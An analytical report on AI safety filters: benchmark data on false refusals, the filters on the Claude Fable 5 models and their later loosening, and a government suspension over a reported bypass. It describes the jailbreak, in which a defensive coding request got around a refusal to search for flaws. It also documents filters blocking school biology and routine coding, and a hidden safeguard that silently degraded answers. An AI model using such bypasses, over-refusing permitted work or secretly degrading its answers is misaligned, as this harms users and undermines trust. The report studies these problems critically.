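
Companies that rent a model from a cloud platform can switch on the platform's filters. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compared the filters on three large platforms, which it did not name. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells products for protecting AI systems and so benefits if built-in filters look inadequate. The tests, finished before 10 March 2025, used the same chat model on every platform, with all filters at their strictest settings. They included 1,000 harmless everyday requests, such as mathematics questions, encyclopedia-style questions and requests to review Python code. They also included 123 attacks from a public benchmark, all of which had worked before.

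| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked by the input filter (of 1,000) | Attacks blocked by the input filter (of 123) | Answers the model failed to refuse that the output filter blocked (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 1 | 65 | 9 |
| Platform 2 | 6 | 112 | 13 |
| Platform 3 | 131 | 114 | 8 |

Platform 3 blocked two more attacks than Platform 2, but also 125 more harmless prompts. Ninety-five of the harmless prompts it blocked were mathematics questions, which hardly resemble attacks. Every harmless prompt that Platforms 1 and 2 blocked was a request to review code.

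The last column comes from a separate run without input filters. The model itself refused 109 of the 123 attacks in that run, which left 14 answers, too few to rank the platforms. The output filters made almost no mistakes on harmless prompts, which fits the earlier point that an answer gives a filter more information.

The false-positive rates are also rough. One flag in 1,000 is compatible with a true rate from under 0.01% to over 0.5%. Testing at the strictest settings probably overstates the false-positive rates customers see by default, and the figures are not always consistent. For example, Unit 42 says that Platform 1 missed 51 attacks, although blocking 65 of 123 would leave 58. The comparison still shows that filters with nearly the same detection rate can differ twentyfold in how many harmless prompts they block, though the platforms may have changed their filters in the year and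 a half since.

### Who gets refused most

Anthropic's 2025 classifiers blocked chemistry conversations far more often than general traffic, and other tests have found similar gaps between languages and subjects.

False refusal rates can vary by language. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on 400 open questions about medical knowledge in each of nine languages and counted outright refusals. GPT-4o refused none in English, German or Spanish, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, which together account for 14 of its 16 refusals. The newer GPT-5.4 refused two questions out of 3,600 and Gemini 3 Flash refused none, so this gap may be closing in the models themselves. It may persist in filters, since guard models such as WildGuard are much less accurate in Arabic than in English.

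Refusals can cluster on a profession's most important questions. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test built on military rules, Qwen 3 Next refused 1.7% of the questions and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 1.1%. The refusals tended to be on topics such as the treatment of detainees or when soldiers may open fire, where someone trying to follow the rules most needs an answer.

The largest differences found so far are in biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), from the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, contains 47 protein-design tasks, each in three versions that differ only in the protein. The benign version uses a human protein, such as EGFR, a common target for cancer drugs. The borderline version uses one from a dangerous germ, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from an organism under the tightest controls. The team ran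 each version five times on each of 19 models in May 2026.

| Model | Benign version refused | Dual-use version refused | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5% | 95.3% | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 67 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0% | 81.7% | 79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13 |

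Kimi refused most often but barely distinguished a cancer drug from a toxin. Grok refused less than any of the first four models and told the versions apart best. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused the benign version more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, which already refused 100% of the dual-use requests. On this test, the change made the model less useful to biologists without improving safety.

Refusal rates also varied by task. The four Claude models in the test together refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Nearly all their refusals cited safety policy in the same terms, which Weidener and colleagues take as a sign of a filter around the model rather than case-by-case judgement. Changing the system prompt moved the Claude models' refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, while the rates of the other models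 in that check moved by at least 26.7 points. A laboratory that explains its work in the system prompt may therefore get more answers from some providers' models but almost no more from Anthropic's.

The last column of the table measures how well a model separates the versions, but it counts every dual-use refusal as correct. A model would therefore score higher by refusing all the dual-use prompts, even though they still have a legitimate research purpose and developers of vaccines and antitoxins have to work with these proteins.

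## Claude Fable 5: a deliberately broad filter and its narrowing

Developers were already complaining about the filter on Claude Opus 4.7 when Weidener and colleagues tested the model on protein design in May 2026. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, which relays reporting by The Register, traces the problem to an updated classifier that enforces Anthropic's usage policy. Users said it flagged ordinary programming conversations, computational work on protein structures and course material on cybersecurity. It also stopped prompts in Russian, and over the API it ignored exemptions Anthropic had approved for security work. In April alone, users posted more than 30 such reports on the GitHub page for Claude Code. That count is a poor measure of how often the filter erred, since most people whose requests it stops never file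 a report.

Two months later, on 9 June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, with filters that deliberately blocked much of this work. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic reserved for a small group of vetted organisations, but with stricter safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers covered three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs.

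The cybersecurity filter covered the steps of an attack surrounding the exploit, such as scouting a network and moving through it, because Fable 5 could carry out many of them in sequence. The biology filter changed more. Anthropic's earlier classifiers had blocked a narrow selection of questions about biological weapons, and the company was no longer sure this was enough. It worried about well-funded attackers and about models that could now do laboratory design work. In one test, models of this class predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, outperforming specialised protein models without training for the task. Gene therapies use viruses of this kind to deliver their payload, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

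Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably separate the two uses, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests to an older model. It later argued that waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the public release by weeks or months.

### A margin of requests blocked on purpose

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the breadth of the cybersecurity filter to its safety margin, under which only requests that look very clearly safe get through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

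A margin helps because a disguise usually lowers a harmful request's score without bringing it down to that of ordinary traffic. Suppose plainly harmful requests score at least 0.8 and rewording can lower a score by 0.3. With a threshold of 0.7, a reworded attack scoring 0.5 gets through. A threshold of 0.45 catches that attack, but it also flags every harmless request that scores between 0.45 and 0.7.

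Anthropic also argues that the margin makes small jailbreaks less serious, because someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. The company put all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June in this minor category. The argument applies only to narrow jailbreaks, since a universal one would get through the margin and everything behind it.

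When attacks are rare, widening the margin blocks many harmless requests for each extra attack it catches. In the hypothetical day of 100 million requests, a filter with 95% recall misses 50 attacks. If widening the margin raised the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points, the filter would block another 100,000 harmless requests to catch at most 50 more attacks, or at least 2,000 harmless requests for each extra attack caught. A provider can defend that ratio only by arguing that a single successful attack could do enormous damage. Anthropic makes this argument about biology, where it thinks misuse could be catastrophic.

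### Four classes of cybersecurity request

In July, Anthropic published a list of what the cybersecurity classifiers were meant to stop, sorted into four classes.

| Class | Example | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block every request |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a client's systems with permission | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate |
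| Low-risk dual use | Listing the services that an organisation exposes to the internet | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, or installing security patches | Allow; a block is probably a false positive |

Anthropic prohibits activities that help attackers much more than defenders. The prohibition includes some techniques that defenders use regularly, such as evading antivirus software, because they are so common in real attacks. High-risk dual-use work is routine for security professionals. These classifiers don't cover fraud, cheating in games or bypassing captchas, although other filters cover some of them.

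The classes are hard to tell apart from text. Under Anthropic's definitions, taking malware apart to study it is benign, but debugging malware is prohibited. An analyst who has to repair a damaged sample before studying it would be doing both.

Searches for software vulnerabilities were even harder to classify. In July, the company classed a search as low-risk if other widely available models could find the same flaw, and as high-risk if they could not. A classifier that reads only the conversation can't easily tell what those models would have found. The line also moves whenever a competitor releases a better model, so the same request might be high-risk in July and low-risk by autumn.

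The classes also affect what Anthropic counts as an error. In the safety report for the next version of the model, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. Fable 5's refusal of a penetration tester's request would therefore not count as an error, as with OpenAI's precision figures.

### Answers from an older model

When a classifier fired on Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the service notified the user. Anthropic said it preferred this to a refusal because Opus 4.8 is highly capable, so its answer is a far better experience for the user than no answer.

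Fallback also makes it easier to argue that Fable 5 is safe, because anyone could already use Opus 4.8 directly, so an attacker whose request falls back to it gains nothing new. Anthropic tested the classifiers with Fable 5 set to block requests outright, and the model made no progress on the company's cyberattack tasks. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, the test included no attempts to evade the safeguards, so it measures how much the filter covers, not how hard it is to evade.

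Because each false alarm harms the user less, a provider can tolerate more of them. A filter that stops 53 harmless requests for each attack does much less damage if those users get a slightly weaker answer instead of a refusal. But Anthropic says that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows with the length and complexity of the task. Someone who asks what a cell membrane does therefore loses almost nothing, while someone analysing a large genetic dataset loses most of what they were paying for.

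Users could also miss the switch, or get no answer at all. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event instead of in the answer. Independent testers had to search the logs to find out which tasks Opus 4.8 had done; otherwise they would have credited its work to Fable 5. The article adds that the filters refused some flagged prompts outright. An outside test run through Claude Code also produced refusals, with an error message saying that the request appeared to violate Anthropic's usage policy. The test's report warns that when one agent directs others, one such error can stop the whole job.

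### Under 5% of sessions, and every school biology question

Anthropic said at launch that its early data showed the safeguards triggering in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Outsiders who asked about biology got a very different impression. Business Insider's *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 Safeguards Block Requests on Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a reporter asking simple questions about cancer, including what the different types are and how misinformation about it spreads online. Claude switched to Opus 4.8 and showed a notice that the safety measures flagged most messages on cybersecurity or biology and might flag harmless ones.

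*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, the small, self-published outside test that ran into those error messages, counted how many questions were blocked. It used the first 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, the set of exam questions on which Sharma and colleagues had tested Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. It sent each question to Fable 5 in a separate session, with an instruction to reply with only the letter of the answer. It then sent the same 120 questions to Opus 4.8, which answered all of them.

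| Subject | Questions | Blocked on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 | 15 |
| Virology | 15 | 11 |
| College chemistry | 15 | 9 |
| College medicine | 15 | 8 |
| Computer security | 15 | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 45 | 0 |
| All | 120 | 43 (36%) |

The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which of the senses detect chemicals. The test's report highlights that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, but the samples are so small that this is weak evidence of a real difference. If the filter treated the two subjects alike, all four of the unblocked questions would still be in virology about 5% of the time. The evidence that the filter blocked school biology at a very high rate is much stronger, because 15 blocks out of 15 would be unlikely if the true rate were below about 78%.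 By the same reasoning, the true rate for computer-security questions could be as high as about 22%, even though none of the 15 was blocked.

The 36% and the 5% can both be right because they average over different things. Half the test's questions were on biology, chemistry and medicine, while Anthropic averaged over whatever its users were doing. If 3% of sessions involved biology or chemistry and all of them fell back, and other filters stopped another 1%, Anthropic's rate would be 4%. A biology student who asked about biology in every session would have a rate of 100%, while an accountant's would be close to zero.

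The company's figure also counts sessions, so a session with twenty fallbacks counts the same as a session with one. It includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News notes, so it is an upper limit on the share of sessions with a false alarm. The figure can also fall without any improvement in the filter if users, such as biologists, learn what it blocks and take those questions to another model.

The test's report attributes the biology blocks to a classifier that misfired because it couldn't tell coursework from research. In August, however, Anthropic said it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked on purpose. On that account, the classifier correctly applied a crude rule when it blocked the giraffe question. The computer security results fit this explanation. Anthropic's four classes list education as benign, and the cybersecurity filter let all 15 exam questions through,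 while the biology filter had no comparable exceptions yet.

### The safeguard that users could not see

*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* points out that the launch post left out a further Fable 5 safeguard. Anthropic planned to degrade answers about developing rival models without telling the user, as it described in the model's 319-page system card. Examples in the card included building the infrastructure for training such models and designing specialised chips. Anthropic wrote that recent models had become able to speed up their own development and that it was concerned about the overall pace of AI progress, according to the passage in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026). Its terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

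The protest began within hours of the launch. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the main objections. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best tools for his work in an underhand way. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was keeping for itself a use it denied to everyone else, which would still advance the frontier and would concentrate power. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on science and technology, thought the policy strengthened the claim that AI companies use safety as a cover for monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, objected that the policy would hamper medical researchers whose work involves developing AI.

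Most of these critics objected to more than the number of people affected, which Anthropic expected to be small. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Lambert found the visible cybersecurity and biology filters frustrating but thought Anthropic was within its rights and consistent in using them. He considered the hidden filter the damaging one.

Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to evade, because a notice shows evaders which wording triggered the filter, and they can rephrase until it stops appearing. But honest users need the notice to report a mistake, switch to another model or distrust a weak answer. Without it, a researcher might build for weeks on deliberately poor code. Secrecy also hinders outside measurement. Anyone could count the biology blocks by reading error messages, but to detect a hidden limit, a tester would have to show that the answers were worse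 than they should have been.

On 10 June, the day after the launch, an Anthropic spokesperson apologised, telling Fortune that the company had made the wrong trade-off and would make the safeguard visible. The spokesperson warned that users might get more false positives while the company refined the classifiers. A visible filter plausibly has to cover more requests than a hidden one, since people can probe its limits, and some of those extra requests will be legitimate.

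The restriction itself stayed. The developer Willison (2026) welcomed the change in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. The deeplearning.ai article lists AI model engineering among the subjects that Fable 5's classifiers screened.

### What 85% fewer biology fallbacks means

The cybersecurity filter became broader before it narrowed. Anthropic retrained it in June, after a government order had taken the model offline, and the new version flagged more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic loosened the biology filter first. On 7 August, its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reported that biology-related fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in the company's testing across its products.

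Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts on the changes, and retrained the classifier. It expected far fewer fallbacks when users asked about symptoms, laboratory results or schoolwork, and said that clinicians would get more help too.

Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's reason is that the harmless and harmful versions of this work can involve identical steps. Live vaccine makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the developers of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, began by isolating toxic components of snake venom. The company conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The change therefore mainly helped patients, students and doctors,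 and the researchers in the RefusalBench tests would probably have noticed little difference.

Fallbacks can become less frequent for several reasons. The classifier may have become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones. The provider may have raised the threshold, which flags fewer harmless requests but lets more attacks through. Or the provider may have changed the rule to allow requests it used to block deliberately.

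Much of the August reduction must have come from the change in the rule, which in June was meant to block nearly all biology and in August only harmful and dual-use biology. A question about giraffes would stop falling back even if the classifier had not improved. But the classifier probably had to improve too, because dangerous biology is harder to recognise than biology in general. Anthropic says that it now detects subtler differences between benign and dual-use requests.

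The 85% drop in fallbacks does not establish how much of the change was improvement, or whether it let more attacks through. If the launch filter had stopped 99% of harmful biology requests and the new one stopped 95%, the new one would have missed five times as many, and fallbacks would still have fallen by about 85%. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would generally still fire on harmful and dual-use biology, but it gave no recall figure and no results from attempts to jailbreak the new version.

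### What Fable 5.1 was allowed to do

Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard’* described the same change as a 60% reduction in false positives. These are different quantities because interventions include correct blocks, so a rule change can reduce interventions without correcting any false positives.

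Axios also listed 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. This figure almost certainly repeats the August reduction, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the model has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

Anthropic changed the cybersecurity rule in Fable 5.1, which will search source code, the text that programmers write, for vulnerabilities at any user's request. It still refuses to search compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that companies ship to customers. Anthropic reasons that defenders usually have the source code of their own software and attackers often do not. This distinction is easier for a classifier to apply than July's comparison with other models, but it protects open-source software less well, because attackers can download that code too. A reported method for making Fable 5 identify vulnerabilities had prompted the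 government's order in June, and by September much of that behaviour was permitted.

The system card also contains evidence that the filter made fewer mistakes on work the rules had always allowed. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions, such as writing secure code or responding to a break-in. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5 did. Both versions of the rules classed such work as benign, so the new rule on vulnerabilities cannot explain much of the difference.

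The comparison could still reflect a higher threshold, so the figures on missed attacks matter. Anthropic published some for Fable 5.1, though not for the August update. The classifiers caught every harmful cybersecurity request in Anthropic's collection, which covers the prohibited and high-risk classes. In a separate test, an automated attacker had up to 400 calls to the model to complete a task such as encrypting a victim's files. The attacker could tell when the filter blocked it, and could go back to an earlier point and try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5.

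If these results hold, the classifier got better at telling attack from defence. But a collection on which the filter scores 100% can't show a small decline, and Anthropic chose both the examples and the attacker. Neither test measures the harm from making vulnerability searches available to everyone, because requests that the new rule allows can't count as misses. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1's filter is still more likely to fire than Opus 5's, and attributes this to a wider safety margin for a more capable model.

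Commercial pressure also favoured a narrower filter. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Providers hear from blocked customers, but attackers who get through have every reason to stay quiet. Published figures on missed attacks are therefore more important each time a provider announces fewer blocks.

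### Fable 5.2 in November

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, according to Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026). Early testing across Anthropic's chat service, Claude Code and Cowork showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. By area, cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

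These percentages imply what kind of block was most common before. If x is the share of Fable 5.1's blocks that concerned cybersecurity, and the rest concerned biology, then

0.60x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.55

which gives x = 0.75. Cybersecurity therefore accounted for roughly three-quarters of the blocks, ignoring the smaller filters. This is plausible for a model that programmers use heavily, after the August update had removed most of the biology fallbacks.

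| Announced | Area | Reported reduction | What Anthropic reported about missed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Biology | About 85% fewer fallbacks | The classifier still generally fires on harmful and dual-use requests; no figure |
| 1 September | Cybersecurity | About 60% fewer interventions per session | All harmful test requests caught; resistance to an automated attacker similar to Fable 5's |
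| 9 November | Cybersecurity and biology | About 60% and 40% fewer blocks | Safeguards as robust as Fable 5.1's |

Multiplying the successive cuts, cybersecurity blocks would be at roughly 16% of their original level (0.40 × 0.40) and biology blocks at roughly 9% (0.15 × 0.60). The true totals could differ a good deal, because Anthropic counted fallbacks in August, interventions per session in September and blocks in November. The system card compares Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 at launch, before June's retraining made the cybersecurity filter stricter. Neither Help Net Security nor Mediasat reports an update to the 5% session figure, which would show more directly how often users are interrupted.

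Neither of them explains how much of the latest reduction came from better discrimination and how much from allowing more. The high-risk tasks remain blocked on Fable 5.2, which sends requests for penetration testing and exploit writing to Opus 4.8 and most biology research to Opus 5. Organisations that need the full model for such work have to apply for Mythos 5.2.

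## The June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 over a reported bypass

A US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 three days after it went on sale. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around its cybersecurity filter. Officials treated this as a threat to national security, while Anthropic considered it minor. The company retrained the filter, put the model back on sale after 19 days, and then proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is.

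### From the Amazon report to the return

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to its models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the evening of 11 June to share its researchers' report, and at least five other companies had called by the next morning. Amazon's reason for testing the model is unclear, but Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* relays a Politico report that the government had asked Amazon for feedback.

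| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations |
| 11 June | Amazon tells officials about the bypass |
| 12 June | The export-control order arrives in the late afternoon, and users lose access by about 10 p.m. |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
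| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with cloud platforms to follow |

The two sides describe 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Both accounts come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute. The written order followed at 5:21 p.m., and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order didn't specify the concern either. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

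The order barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they lived. *Fix this code* (Kahn, 2026) explains that US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a noncitizen as an export even when that person is in the United States. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

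### What the bypass produced, and who was worried

The Amazon researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a firm that advises on handling software vulnerabilities, read their report at Anthropic's request. She writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems but helped with an ordinary defensive task on the same code, which it could do only by finding the flaws. The researchers then manually turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

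The government published little about its reasons, so most accounts rely on unnamed officials. One told Axios that other companies' models were not a national security threat because none of them passed the bar that Mythos had set. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, said the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports much the same complaint from a senior official. By these last two accounts, the government was reacting to Anthropic's response at least as much as to the bypass.

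Financial Express, citing Semafor, reported that officials also suspected a group linked to China had already used the method. It is unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic replied that nobody at the White House had raised this with the company, and that it blocks access from China.

Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with stricter safeguards. If a simple request got past those safeguards within two days of launch, officials could reasonably worry about what a determined attacker could get from the model, even if the reported flaws were not dangerous in themselves.

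### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic argued that Fable 5 had revealed nothing that other models could not. It tested other models on the material in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tried on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic also argued that the bypass had unlocked only work in the safety margin, meaning probably harmless work that the filter blocks as a precaution. It warned that an industry-wide standard of recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases by leading developers.

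The comparison with other models is good evidence that the reported output gave attackers little they didn't already have, but weaker evidence about the method. Flaws that are already public or that researchers planted for a test may be easy to find, so the comparison does not show whether the same method would have worked on harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that other models miss.

The safety-margin argument applies better to the search for flaws than to the exploit. Anthropic's list of categories, published in July, classes exploit development as high-risk work, which the filter is supposed to block outright. A single exploit that Haiku 4.5 can also write is a poor reason to recall a product, but the filter seems to have missed something it was built to stop.

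Most of the outside experts who spoke up took Anthropic's side. Moussouris called the reported behaviour the most valuable thing an AI model can do for defenders, who constantly find, fix and test. She argued that removing it would make the model worse at repairing software. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter, organised by the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos, asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but not uniquely so. Moussouris acknowledges that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so the letter is better evidence of how much defenders value these models than of how serious the bypass was.

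Kahn gives the opposing argument that an attacker could use the same process to find flaws in someone else's code. CNAS described the severity as contested and blamed the crisis on the lack of any standing process for assessing such reports. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from deeplearning.ai, expresses doubt that governments should intervene in model releases at all and calls for a predictable process if they do. It discloses that the site's founder, Andrew Ng, is on Amazon's board.

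Politics makes the order harder to interpret. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, after the company declined to provide a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. An unnamed source told Axios that the company's choice of Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a partisan opponent, may have inflamed the dispute. The security concern may still have been sincere, but the severity of the government's response is a poor measure of how serious the jailbreak was.

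### Retraining the filter

During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government and trained a new version of the cybersecurity classifier to target the behaviour in the report. Anthropic says the new version blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, verified the 99% figure. Anthropic says only that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

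A blocked request falls back to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had just named among the models that could find the flaws in Amazon's report. For those flaws, the patch may have changed which model answered more than it changed what an attacker could learn. The patch would matter more for flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

*Rapid Response*, a 2024 paper by Peng, Michael and colleagues, shows how a developer can patch a filter quickly after observing a handful of attacks, in some tests only one of each kind. A language model wrote many variations on each attack, a step the paper calls proliferation, and the team trained defences on the results. The best of the five methods they compared was fine-tuning a classifier that reads the user's input. It cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold, and of attacks of other kinds more than 15-fold.

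For example, if 24% of attacks had succeeded before the patch, a 240-fold cut would leave 0.1% of the familiar kinds succeeding, and a 15-fold cut would leave 1.6% of the unfamiliar ones. The 15-fold cut would still be a large improvement, but unfamiliar attacks would succeed 16 times as often as familiar ones. Training a classifier on variations of a reported attack helps it recognise attacks similar to that one. Anthropic didn't explain in its announcement how it trained the June classifier, though it had used variations to patch its 2025 classifiers.

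The over-99% figure describes one technique, and an attacker who knows Anthropic has blocked it will try another. A patch can even weaken a filter against other attacks, as Tehabsim and colleagues found. To test whether a patch has strengthened a filter in general, a developer would need attacks from people who had not seen the training examples.

### The cost in routine coding

Many jailbreaks contain wording that ordinary users rarely type, such as an elaborate role-play, so a classifier can learn to recognise it without blocking many harmless requests. The Amazon researchers had made a request that programmers make every day. A classifier that blocks it has to rely on subtler differences, and Anthropic conceded that the new version flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Moussouris had predicted this kind of side effect.

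Suppose 10 million of the invented day's 100 million requests ask for help repairing code, and 100 of those come from attackers using the reported method. If the patched filter stops 99 of the 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it interrupts about 100,000 programmers' requests, or roughly 1,000 for each attack it stops. Coding agents add to the problem because they send so many requests.

Anthropic gave no figure for the increase. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* points out that users had complained before the suspension that the model was too restrictive. Within days of its return, some complained again that coding tasks were more restricted. When Resilient Cyber's writer used Fable 5 to look for recent research on jailbreaks, the filter sent the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic relaxed much of this restriction in September with Fable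 5.1.

### Reports from outside researchers

Rapid retraining depends on hearing about attacks early. Anthropic therefore opened a programme for security researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It runs on HackerOne, the bug-bounty platform Anthropic had used for its earlier tests. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports the launch alongside the model's return. Anthropic also said it was setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

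The company also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, notify the government of them, and let officials test each new safeguard. If this arrangement had existed in June, the Amazon report might have reached Anthropic and the Commerce Department at the same time, but they would still have disagreed about how serious the bypass was.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes.

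| Axis | What it measures | What gives a low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Scanners or other public models can already do the same |
| Breadth | How many distinct offensive tasks or targets the method works on | The method works on only one vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack | The attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries |
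| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could learn the method | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

The first two axes describe what the attacker gains, and the other two describe how soon the jailbreak could cause trouble. The reviewers add the four scores to get a provisional level (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). But if capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or well known it is.

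Reviewers may raise the provisional level if they think the scores understate the danger, but they may not lower it. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include an especially dangerous output, a weakness that will take a long time to patch, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with others. The rule against lowering the level protects against a company downgrading an embarrassing finding after it has been scored, though the company could still influence the scores.

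Mitchell reports an example from each end of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4, and a harmless database-attack example like those in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

One of Anthropic's examples concerns Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model that month and the model had found the flaw when no other tool could. The jailbreak would score high for capability gain, but if it worked on nothing else, it would score zero for breadth, which would limit the total. Reviewers could then raise the level, because a new critical flaw in widely deployed software is one of the listed grounds for doing so.

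If someone jailbreaks a present-day model and it finds the same flaw, the jailbreak rates CJS-0. Every scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. The model's output is the same in both cases; only the tools available to everyone else have changed.

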